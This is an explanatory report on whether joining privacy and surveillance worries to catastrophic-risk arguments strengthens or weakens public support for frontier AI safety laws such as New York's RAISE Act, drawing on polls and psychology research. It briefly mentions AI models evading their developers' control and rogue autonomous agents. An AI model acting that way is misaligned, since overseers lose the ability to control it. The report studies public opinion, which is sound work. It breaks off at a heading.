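# How joining privacy, surveillance and other AI harms affects public support for frontier AI safety rules

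## What is being joined together, and what counts as support

In the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), bundling means joining several of the harms people fear from AI in one message, law or alliance. Since 2023 lawmakers have begun to regulate the most capable AI models because they fear disasters such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, a ruinous cyberattack, or a system its makers can no longer control. Most people who worry about AI have more everyday harms in mind. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, reports a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered American voters by the think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO, in which 90% were concerned about how technology companies collect, store and use their personal data. The pace of AI development, the nearest item Whittaker reports to a fear of losing control, ranked in the bottom half of their concerns.

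People who want rules against disaster can campaign on disaster alone, or also on privacy and surveillance, which far more people already fear. The wider campaign might bring in many new supporters, but it might also lose its focus on disaster, or add the opponents of privacy law to the opponents of safety law. Public support is much of what campaigners have against well-funded opponents. In spring 2026 one pro-industry group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend over $100 million on Republican candidates, according to Transformer's newsletter article *AI populism's safety problem*.

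### The rules and the harms

Frontier-risk rules are legal duties on the developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, meant to prevent large-scale harm. Safety testing, incident reporting and the ability to shut a system down are typical examples. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows what such duties look like in a statute. It applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue must:

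- publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in that case, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft
- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments
- report a critical safety incident to a state office within 72 hours, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
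- send that office regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally
- make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act requires companies to publish their own safety thresholds and keep to them, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. None of these duties concerns personal data. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A similar California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*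 (2025) notes that California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI, misused or out of control, causes mass death or permanent loss of human control. Human extinction is the extreme case, and many writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction or something comparably final. The RAISE Act sets a much lower legal threshold for catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A voter who thinks extinction from AI is far-fetched can still support a law written in these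 terms.

Immediate harms are those AI already causes, such as loss of privacy, surveillance, scams, discrimination, job loss and harm to children. The two categories differ in timing and scale, and some cases are hard to classify. A government's use of AI to watch its whole population, for example, would start as an immediate harm and could become a permanent one.

Privacy worries are about who holds a person's data and what they do with it, while surveillance worries are about who is watching. A shop that uses a customer's records to set her individual grocery prices invades her privacy even if nobody is watching her. Voters in Whittaker's survey ranked that prospect above terrorism. A police force that tracks someone across a city with AI cameras is surveilling him even if it never loses or sells the footage.

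Surveillance may be by companies or the state, and people differ over which they fear more. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 52% of voters named big tech the greater threat and 47% big government, whereas in 2019 more named big government. Opposition to the surveillance of Americans at home was a dominant theme in open-ended answers about AI in war that Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) collected in May. Frontier-risk rules give a state office information about companies, which may appeal to someone who fears companies but not to someone who fears the state. The RAISE Act also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it does little for a voter worried about federal surveillance.

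### One clause, three kinds of bundling

Suppose a state senator drafts a bill that requires developers to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. A colleague suggests adding a privacy clause that bars the same developers from training models on people's private messages without consent.

The senator might leave the bill alone and change only the advertising. The leaflet now warns that AI companies are reading your messages and also building systems they may be unable to control. This is a message bundle, one appeal that names several harms. Worry about privacy might increase worry about uncontrolled AI, or support for testing, which is called spillover. Or, if one of the two arguments seems weak to the reader, it may reduce the effect of the stronger one, which psychologists call dilution.

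If the clause goes into the bill, the bill becomes a policy package, a single law that deals with several harms. The clause can bring opponents as well as supporters. An advertising firm that doesn't object to model testing may strongly object to the consent requirement. Researchers often study packages with conjoint experiments, surveys in which people rate or choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released in 2026, is a real but far looser package. It would ban new data centres until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", spread its economic gains and stop it raising electricity prices. Transformer judged the bill badly thought out and quoted a critic who called it a "progressive policy grab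 bag".

In a coalition, organisations with different grievances campaign for the same rule. A privacy group might join a senator's campaign for an AI safety bill because the bill includes a privacy clause. It might also join without the clause, in exchange for help with a bill of its own. The bargaining between the groups matters most, especially who gives way if the governor offers to sign only half the bill. On an effective altruism forum, Joseph Miller described a planned London protest by PauseAI UK, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with current harms. He wrote that most people in AI safety favour such joint protests in theory but have misgivings once they face partners who do not stress existential risk.

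A campaign can do any one of these without the others, and a result about one does not carry over to the rest. For example, an experiment may show that people like a leaflet about privacy and runaway AI, but a bill with clauses on both may still fail in committee.

### Why 80% support can lose

"Public support" can mean several things. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it, and point out that neither translates directly into how people act. They also warn that survey results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

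Breadth is how many people support a rule, and intensity is how strongly they support it. Whittaker found that 84% supported safety standards for the most powerful models, 58% strongly, while 89% supported protection for victims of scams and deepfakes, 74% strongly. The two proposals therefore differ by five points in breadth and sixteen in intensity. Salience is how high an issue ranks among people's priorities for government, and AI ranks low. In a March poll of voters by Fox News (2026), 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, behind inflation at 86%, healthcare at 81% and several other worries.

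A rule with 80% support can still fail because politicians respond to the people who will vote, give money or turn up over an issue. Drutman, in *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, describes an extreme case with two parties, Red and Black, and three issues. Suppose the voters form five equal groups. On each issue, four groups agree with Red and one agrees with Black, a different group each time, so Red has 80% support on every issue. But each of the three dissenting groups cares only about the issue on which it agrees with Black and votes accordingly, so Black wins with 60% of the vote.

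Frontier-risk rules seem to face the same problem, though no real electorate is that tidy. Many people support the rules but most of them have other priorities, while the companies bound by the rules care a great deal. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the same forum, compares an October 2025 Gallup poll, in which 80% supported AI safety and data security rules even if they slowed development, with a PauseAI protest of about 300 people. A petition against a data centre in one small town had 1,800 signatures.

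When 84% of voters already say they support safety standards, adding a privacy argument can win over few new people. If it helps, it will mostly be by making existing supporters care more or rank the issue higher, and most polls don't measure either effect.

### The quarrel over distraction

The debate over whether fears about different AI harms strengthen or weaken one another became public in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

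The editors of *Nature* replied in June with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that talk of all-powerful machines draws attention away from real problems, and that it suits technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating them. Price (2024) quotes this argument in order to attack it in *Big bang, low bar*. An article in *Scientific American* made a similar charge against corporate labs, whose reports on existential risk "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A position paper by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, argues that attention shifts because imagined catastrophes come with enormous hypothetical numbers, while present harms are hard to count.

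Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the strongest version of the claim, arguing that AI companies respond to evidence of harm by pointing to bigger future harms, much as tobacco companies responded by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril notes that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen adopted the language of extinction in September 2023 and months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act, but the article offers no evidence that the first caused the second.

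The distraction claim has two versions, one about the public and one about lawmakers. The first holds that people who hear about extinction care less about bias or privacy, but later survey experiments have not found that loss of concern. The second holds that governments have limited time and firms can steer how they use it, which no survey of the public can refute. Both versions are about extinction crowding out other harms, as *Nature*'s editors feared it would crowd out privacy. Campaigners for frontier-risk rules need to know whether privacy would crowd out extinction, and evidence about one direction does not settle the other.

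The first replies came within weeks. Price and Connelly (*Nature and the Machines*, 2023) called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the problems are connected. If addictive algorithms worsen a mental health crisis, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. Brauner and Chan (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023) argued in *TIME* for discussing both. Price later added that governing AI responsibly means dealing with both, and compared attending to only one to working with a hand tied behind one's back.

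This reply treats the worries as what economists call complements, where more of one adds to the other, rather than substitutes, where more of one means less of the other. Price and Connelly show that a sensible person could hold both worries, but their argument doesn't settle the empirical question of whether voters who acquire one tend to acquire the other. Price also concedes that time and money are limited, though he thinks this favours a joint approach.

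Some campaigners have based a strategy on the reply. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another forum post, proposes going to unions, churches and town halls and building on shared objections to concentrated power, even where people's reasons differ. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence can attract only a limited number of people for now.

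In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Leicht accepts that other grievances would bring people in, but he sees that as the danger. He argues that complicated arguments about loss of control will not fill a mass movement, so organisers will have to draw on job fears, environmental concerns and dislike of technology companies. Movements also hold on to fixed demands, while useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level of capability, for example, would already be out of date. It would also lack a visible measure of success, such as road deaths, to justify a change of course. Leicht therefore expects easier causes to take over and turn the movement into an "everything bagel of populist commitments", which politicians can satisfy with AI laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. He also expects opponents to dismiss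 genuine public support as manufactured once they learn who paid for the organising.

He is open to some alliances but prefers separate, narrow groups, and cites Encode, a youth organisation that made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. The data-centre bill gives his fear some support. Transformer called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and noted that Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. But the bill had virtually no chance of passing, so it is evidence of what its sponsors wanted to talk about, not of what a coalition would trade away. The same article acknowledges that populism may be the only way to get people to listen to extinction worries at all.

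The three positions predict different things for the privacy clause:

| | Privacy in the message | Privacy clause in the law | Alliance with privacy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worries compete for attention | Support for model testing falls as people turn to privacy | Lawmakers work on the privacy clause and neglect testing | Time and money spent on one cause are lost to the other |
| Worries reinforce each other | Support for testing rises, or at least holds | The bill gains more supporters than it loses | The groups win laws that neither could win alone |
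| A wide agenda makes enemies and loses focus | Support may rise, but politicians can no longer tell what it is for | New opponents appear, and testing is the part that goes in negotiations | The partner with more members sets the demands |

If an experiment found that support for testing held steady after people read about privacy, that would count against the first row. It would barely affect Leicht's argument, which is about negotiations between organisations. The evidence on those comes from the history of actual bills and campaigns.

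## How one worry could strengthen or weaken another

A voter reads in the senator's leaflet that AI companies are going through people's private messages, and then that they may lose control of their own systems. She could become more or less supportive of the testing bill. Psychologists have competing accounts of how people combine several arguments or fears, and sociologists have studied how movements join causes together. Most of their tests concern subjects far from AI, such as railway lines, the pandemic and European energy policy.

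### Adding and averaging

If the voter adds, every argument in favour contributes something, and a second one helps however weak it is. If she averages, she forms one overall impression, and a mediocre argument can drag it down. The psychologist Norman Anderson, who developed the averaging model in the 1960s and 1970s, treated the result as a weighted mean:

judgement = (w₀·s₀ + w₁·s₁ + … + wₙ·sₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

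Here s₀ is her attitude before she reads anything, and w₀ is the weight she gives it. Each later s is how strong she finds an argument, and the matching w is the weight she gives that argument.

This example uses invented figures on a scale from 0 to 10, with every weight equal to 1. A reader starts at 4 and reads an argument of strength 8, which raises her to (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. A further argument of strength 5 lowers her to (4 + 8 + 5) / 3 = 5.67, even though 5 is above her starting point. An argument of strength 7 would instead raise her to (4 + 8 + 7) / 3 = 6.33.

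In general, if her current judgement is A and the total weight behind it is W, an extra argument of strength s and weight w gives a new judgement of (W·A + w·s) / (W + w). The change is w·(s − A) / (W + w). Weights are positive, so the new argument helps only if it is stronger than her current average (s > A). It can still be weaker than the best argument in the leaflet, as the 7 was weaker than the 8.

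The same argument can therefore raise a sceptic's support and lower a supporter's. A reader who starts at 8 and reads the argument of strength 8 stays at 8, and the argument of strength 7 then takes her down to 7.67. Most voters already say they support safety standards for the most powerful models. If these voters average the arguments with their existing view, dilution is a bigger danger with them than with the undecided, unless they hold that view so firmly that its weight, w₀, outweighs everything in the leaflet.

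Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, ran four experiments to compare whether people add up the strength of arguments or average it. Participants read a made-up article or post promoting a project, then rated the project on a five-point scale. In Study 1a, the strong argument for renovating a cultural centre was that new heating and insulation would cut energy use and pollution. The three weak arguments were an extra window, better foyer lighting and new terrace tiles. In Study 1b, the strong argument for a new railway route was that it would shorten the journey by half an hour, and the weak ones were fewer curves, less noise and less vibration.

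| Study | Project | Strong argument alone | Strong argument with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Cultural centre | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| 1b | Railway route | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 2 | Swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| 3 | Annual health check | 3.56 | 3.11 with clearly weak ones, 4.07 with moderate ones |

So weak arguments helped the cultural centre and hurt the railway. Obermaier and Koch's explanation is that the cultural centre's weak arguments weren't weak enough. Readers rated them only 0.78 points below the strong one, compared with a gap of 1.31 for the railway. (Another set of ratings in the same paper puts the cultural centre's gap at about 1.0, which is still the smaller.)

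To test the explanation, they had students rate sixteen arguments before Study 2 and used the four weakest, such as removing scratches from tiles. Study 3 compared adding clearly weak arguments, such as a free video about cholesterol, with adding moderate ones, such as dietary tips. The clearly weak arguments lowered support in both studies, while the moderate ones in Study 3 raised it.

Obermaier and Koch treat adding and averaging as separate processes, with the strength of the lesser arguments determining which one occurs. But averaging alone can produce both results, since a moderate argument may lie above a reader's current judgement and raise it, while a weak one may lie below and lower it. The experiments measured readers' final judgements but not how they reached them, so they can't settle which account is right.

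Averaging can also explain why moderate arguments helped in Study 3 while mildly strong reasons made lists less persuasive in *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2016). That paper studied lists of ten reasons that government agencies and a non-profit organisation had drawn up to get people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. The lists mixed mildly strong reasons with very strong ones, and they persuaded people less than shorter lists of only the strongest. On the invented scale, a reader who starts at 4 and sees one argument of strength 8 is at 6, so an argument of 6.5 raises her score. After three arguments of strength 8 she is at 7, so the same 6.5 lowers it.

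These experiments are a limited guide to political campaigns because Obermaier and Koch always put the weak arguments before the strong one and chose topics that participants had little stake in. They suspect that people who care about an issue may find weak arguments stronger, which would make those arguments more likely to add to the strong one's effect.

In the formula, an argument's strength depends on how well it supports this particular proposal, so privacy isn't necessarily a strong argument just because many people worry about it. A voter may be furious about the misuse of her data without seeing it as a reason to test whether models can help people make biological weapons. Obermaier and Koch suggest that readers found their very weakest arguments irrelevant, such as the argument that a health check is a break from routine. A leaflet that just mentions privacy beside the testing bill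 risks the same reaction, and would have a better chance if it explained how outside inspection would catch a company misusing data. If the proposal is a general one to regulate AI companies, privacy may be the strong argument and extinction the one that dilutes it.

### A finite pool of worry

People may also have a limited capacity for worry, so that as worry about one risk rises, worry about others falls. The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed this "finite pool of worry" in 1991, and Elke Weber applied it to climate change in 2006.

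Weber's main evidence came from Argentine farmers, whom Hansen and colleagues asked to make the same planting decisions in two scenarios, the second of which included a forecast of a bad season. With the forecast, the farmers worried more about the climate but less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Weber adds that American fear of terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001 seems to have lowered concern about the environment and about restrictions on civil liberties. The editors of *Nature* feared that talk of AI doom would likewise weaken the concerns that privacy groups work on.

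The pandemic was a much larger test, because researchers had already asked thousands of people how much they worried about climate change. It also tested what matters to campaigners for frontier-risk rules, which is whether an immediate threat reduces worry about a more distant one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, it fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) reports that members of a German household panel became more concerned about health and the economy but no less concerned about the climate.

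*Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) found a small fall in climate worry among 7,998 people in Norway between January 2020 and January 2021. If fear of the virus had caused the fall, the people most afraid of infection should have lost the most climate worry. That pattern did not appear among the 2,065 people who were also asked about infection.

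Attention to climate change behaved differently and fell when the pandemic arrived. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% to 0.064%, according to Evensen and colleagues. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook fell by 80% in spring 2020. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber, measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

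A privacy scandal probably won't make anyone less afraid of uncontrolled AI, but it may push the subject out of conversation, and frontier-risk rules already lack public attention. Support for policies may follow attention too. LMU's *Climate policy* (2024) describes a Europe-wide survey experiment by Seelkopf, Limberg and Genschel, in which people supported climate measures less if the text they read also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than if it covered only the climate. In an American experiment reported in *Credible Threat*, people tended to support policies on whichever threat they were thinking about at the time, the virus or the climate.

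Of these, the European result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to campaign on privacy and catastrophic AI risk together. But the comparison is loose, because the climate measures would have raised people's costs, and a war or a pandemic competes for the same money. A privacy clause and a testing duty would both apply to AI companies, and news about one may keep attention on the other. However, Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people in Britain after years of exposure. Fear of uncontrolled AI is newer and may be easier to displace. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi have tested crowding-out within AI, but they looked at whether worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms, not the reverse.

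Weber also describes a "single action bias", in which people who worry about a risk often take one step against it and then stop, apparently because the step relieves the worry. Farmers in the early 1990s who were concerned about global warming changed their production or their pricing, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Voters who see a legislature pass an AI privacy law might likewise feel that the government has dealt with AI. If so, a senator who wants a testing duty would do better to include it in the same bill than to wait until next year. But this is a guess, because the farmers were protecting their own farms, and voters may not relax in the same way after a law passes.

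### Bad feeling and distrust

Some of the pandemic evidence suggests that worry about one threat increases worry about another. A poster from Sisco's team, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports that when a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) found a related pattern in a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, the odds of high rather than low worry about climate-related weather were 2.35 times those among the people it had affected least. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show that the war caused the worry, and anxious people may simply give high answers to everything. The poster's result is better evidence on that point because the study behind it followed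 the same people over time.

Worry spread unevenly. In the supplementary tables to the same work, worry about the economy rose with COVID-19 case numbers about six times as steeply as worry about the climate did, which makes sense because the pandemic was visibly damaging the economy. If fears about AI behave the same way, worry about privacy should spread most to harms that voters connect with it, so campaigns have a reason to explain the connection.

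A common explanation for spillover is the affect heuristic, a term from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. People often estimate a technology's risks and benefits from whether it feels good or bad to them. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who think a technology is risky tend to see little benefit in it, and vice versa. In 2000, Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested whether feelings cause this pattern by giving people information about only a technology's risks or only its benefits. Many also changed their estimate of the one they hadn't been told about. By this account, a voter who learns that a chatbot company has read her messages feels worse about AI in general, and then finds it easier to believe that AI could escape control.

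Earlier work by Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff shows which hazards produce the strongest feelings. Weber reproduces Slovic's map of 81 hazards, based on people's ratings of fifteen characteristics. Hazards are high on one axis, "dread risk", if they are catastrophic and beyond people's control, such as nuclear fallout. They are high on the other, "unknown risk", if they are new and people can't detect them, such as radiation. A loss of control over advanced AI would presumably be high on both. Loss of privacy involves no mass death, but people can't easily see it happening or control their exposure to it, so the two fears have some features in common. This comparison is based on the definitions of the axes, not on anyone's ratings.

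Some evidence suggests that people judge AI in this broad way. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things AI might do in the next decade. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96% of the variation in how positively people rated these scenarios, while perceived likelihood made no significant difference. The 96% figure applies to scenarios, and individual people are less predictable. Benefit also counted for more than risk, with a coefficient of 0.71 against −0.50. A message that makes AI seem riskier may therefore change the overall feeling less than one that makes it seem less useful, and a story about privacy mostly makes AI seem riskier. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the public with 119 academic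 AI experts and found that the public gave risk more weight relative to benefit than the experts did.

Distrust is more specific than bad feeling. A voter who learns that a company misled her about her messages has a reason to doubt what it says about its safety tests. Rules that require companies to publish their risk assessments and report incidents address that doubt directly, so she could support them without becoming more afraid of extinction. The pandemic studies offer little evidence on this, because the virus was not a company's product.

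A story about police using AI cameras may also make voters trust the state less, including the office that would receive the incident reports. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, found that Europeans who trusted EU institutions more were also more supportive of proposed EU energy policies. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that messages about government surveillance could reduce support for any rule that depends on government enforcement.

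### Joining two causes

Organisers can connect worries themselves rather than wait for them to spread. In 1986 the sociologist David Snow and colleagues described several ways of doing this. They used "frame" to mean the way people interpret a problem, including whom they blame for it. Frame bridging links compatible outlooks that have no organisation in common. Frame extension widens an organisation's agenda to include concerns that are incidental to its purpose but important to the people it wants to recruit.

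An AI safety group would be bridging if it told a privacy group's members, who already object to unaccountable companies, that the same companies test their most powerful models largely in private. The safety group's demands would stay the same. It would be extending if it added a consent rule for training data to its own programme to attract those members. Bridging costs little, while extension commits the group to a second cause and can start arguments about its purpose. The sociologist Robert Benford found such disputes, over ideological purity and turf, in the American nuclear disarmament movement. They resemble what Leicht predicts for a mass movement on AI safety.

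In an experiment that comes close to a test of bridging, Lindahl and colleagues showed 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden the same three EU proposals, on renewable energy, energy efficiency and a minimum energy tax. Half first read an introduction about floods, droughts and climate change, and half read one about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and energy supply. The researchers expected the energy security introduction to win more support. Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.79 with that introduction and 4.76 with the climate one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

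The average effect combined opposite effects on different groups. The researchers had also asked participants which recent crisis had most changed how they saw their future. Compared with the energy introduction, the climate introduction raised support among people who named the climate and lowered it among those who named the economy or immigration. Lindahl and colleagues express the average effect as the sum of each group's effect multiplied by its share of the population. The climate group was 24% of the sample, and the economy and immigration groups together were 41%. If, for illustration, the effect were +0.34 on the climate group and −0.20 on the other two, the gain and the loss would each be about 0.08 and would cancel out.

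The paper also reports that, among people who read the climate introduction, the climate group scored a full point higher than everyone else. People who care most about the climate like climate policy under any introduction, so the evidence about framing comes from comparing the same kind of person under the two introductions. Each participant read exactly one of the two reasons, so the study can't show what happens when a campaign joins two reasons, or whether the climate text repelled economy voters or the energy text attracted them. It does show that a new reason for an unchanged policy can change who supports it without changing how many do.

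### Counting the coalition

The same calculation applies when the senator changes the bill itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people out of 1,000 back a narrow rule on testing. Adding a privacy clause wins over 150 people and loses 40 of the original supporters, which brings support to 510, a majority. A third clause, perhaps a ban on new data centres, wins 30 and loses 80, which leaves 460. Someone who compared only the narrow rule with the three-part bill would see a gain of 60 and conclude that bundling had worked, even though the privacy clause produced all of the gain and the third clause lost the bill its majority.

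It is harder to increase overall support by adding a clause to a rule that is already popular, because the rule has more supporters to lose and fewer people left to win. Suppose 840 people out of 1,000 back safety standards, the share Whittaker found. A clause that wins over a quarter of the other 160 but repels one supporter in twenty gains 40 people and loses 42.

Counting supporters also treats everyone as equally committed. If half of the 40 deserters in the earlier example would have phoned their senator about the testing rule, compared with one in fifteen of the 150 newcomers, the bill gains 110 supporters but loses a net ten phone calls. The deserters may also actively oppose the bill. An advertising firm that loses access to people's messages has more reason to lobby than any of the newcomers, and it isn't counted among the 1,000.

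Applied to privacy and frontier-risk rules, the different accounts predict the following:

| Account | Effect of joining privacy to frontier-risk rules | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Support rises | Whether readers see privacy as any reason at all for the rule |
| Averaging | Support rises among sceptics and may fall among firm supporters | Whether privacy is a stronger reason for this rule than the reader's current average |
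| Finite pool of worry | Fear of uncontrolled AI falls | Whether worry really is limited, which most pandemic studies doubt |
| Finite pool of attention | Fear holds steady but people talk and think less about catastrophe | Whether privacy stories keep AI as a whole in the news |
| Affect heuristic | AI feels worse, so catastrophe seems more plausible and support rises | Whether the story also makes AI seem less useful |
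| Distrust | Support for audits and incident reports rises, even without more fear of catastrophe | Whether people blame the companies or the state |
| Single action bias | A privacy law passed alone weakens demand for a testing law | Whether voters, like farmers, relax after one step |
| Frame bridging | Privacy supporters back an unchanged rule, while some existing supporters may cool | How many people each reason attracts and repels |
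| Frame extension | The movement grows and argues more about its purpose | Whether the original members accept the wider agenda |
| Coalition arithmetic | Support rises if the privacy clause wins more people than it loses | How popular the rule already is, and how strongly the people it loses feel |

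## What polls say about privacy, surveillance and frontier risk

A privacy clause could gain or lose supporters for the senator's testing bill, depending partly on how many people already support testing and how strongly. American pollsters asked about support for testing repeatedly in 2026, but seldom in the same words, and small differences in wording changed the answers a lot.

### Broad support, weaker commitment

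The July survey by the centre-left Third Way and the Democratic pollster GBAO allows the most direct comparison, because the same 1,000 voters rated both frontier-risk rules and rules on everyday harms. These are the figures Whittaker gives for their three leading priorities for policymakers, with "somewhat" worked out by subtraction:

| Proposal | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
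| Protect victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI content | 74% | 15% | 89% |
| Safety standards for chatbots used by children | 70% | 13% | 83% |
| Safety standards for the most powerful AI models | 58% | 26% | 84% |

Total support for the two kinds of safety standard differs by one point, which is within the margin of error of about three points, but strong support differs by twelve. Nearly a third of the people who support standards for powerful models support them only somewhat, compared with about a sixth of those who support each of the other two proposals.

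A privacy argument might make the lukewarm 26% care more, and the poll gives some reason to think that people feel strongly about harms close to their own lives. Voters' top concern was children falling victim to online predators, ahead of the rising cost of living. But none of the three proposals is a privacy law. Although 90% worry about their data, Whittaker gives no figure for support for such a law, so the strong support for protecting scam victims may not extend to privacy.

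Voters also gave most of the proposals high support. A pause on building data centres until AI regulations exist won 65% and was still among the three least popular, so 84% is less impressive than it sounds.

### More people fear for their privacy than for the species

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) is one of the few polls to cover privacy, surveillance and extinction together. It surveyed 2,177 adult citizens from the company's opt-in panel between February 18 and March 1, and its questions were about technology in general, not just AI. On personal privacy, 54% were very concerned and another 29% somewhat concerned. On government surveillance, the figures were 50% and 26%. On the possibility that a technology will end the human race, they were 14% and 26%.

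Polls about AI itself find much the same pessimism on privacy. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July what impact AI would have on "personal privacy and data security" over the next ten years. It found that 69% expected a negative impact and 6% a positive one. This was the worst balance of thirteen areas, though the centre asked about some of the others in an earlier wave and warns against reading them as a single ranking. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 63% thought AI mostly hurt people's privacy and 13% thought it helped. On jobs, the split was 56% to 21%.

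In the Annenberg figures, 29% of heavy AI users expect AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who never use it. The two groups are about equally likely to expect a negative impact on privacy, at 69% and 68%, although non-users are more likely to expect a very negative one (51% compared with 39%). A campaigner's argument about privacy could therefore reach people who like AI and would ignore a general warning about it.

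Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of American adults released on September 30, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Such concern looks far more common in that poll, at 73%, than in YouGov's survey, at 40%. But YouGov asked whether "a technology" *will* cause the end of the human race and let people answer "not sure", which 14% did. Quinnipiac named AI and asked only about a potential threat. The polls were also seven months apart, and Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from wording and how much from people changing their minds.

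People can also be concerned about a possibility without expecting it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed for the magazine *The Argument* between May 29 and June 3 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Frontier-risk rules such as the RAISE Act deal with both dangers, though the result looks bad for campaigns about loss of control. The phrase "used by humans to do harm" is also broad enough to include a government surveilling its citizens, so some of the 52% may have been thinking of weapons and others of scams or cameras.

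In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% of adults support the standards without sharing that concern. A campaign can therefore win support for the rule without first persuading people that extinction is a real prospect.

All these polls named a worry and asked people to rate it. When Fox News asked 1,002 voters in June to describe AI in their own words, only 2% mentioned privacy or regulation, while 5% mentioned threats to jobs and 10% said they were afraid of AI or thought it dangerous. Some of that 10% may have had their data in mind, but most people seem to worry about AI and privacy only once someone mentions it.

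### Opinion held still while the issue climbed

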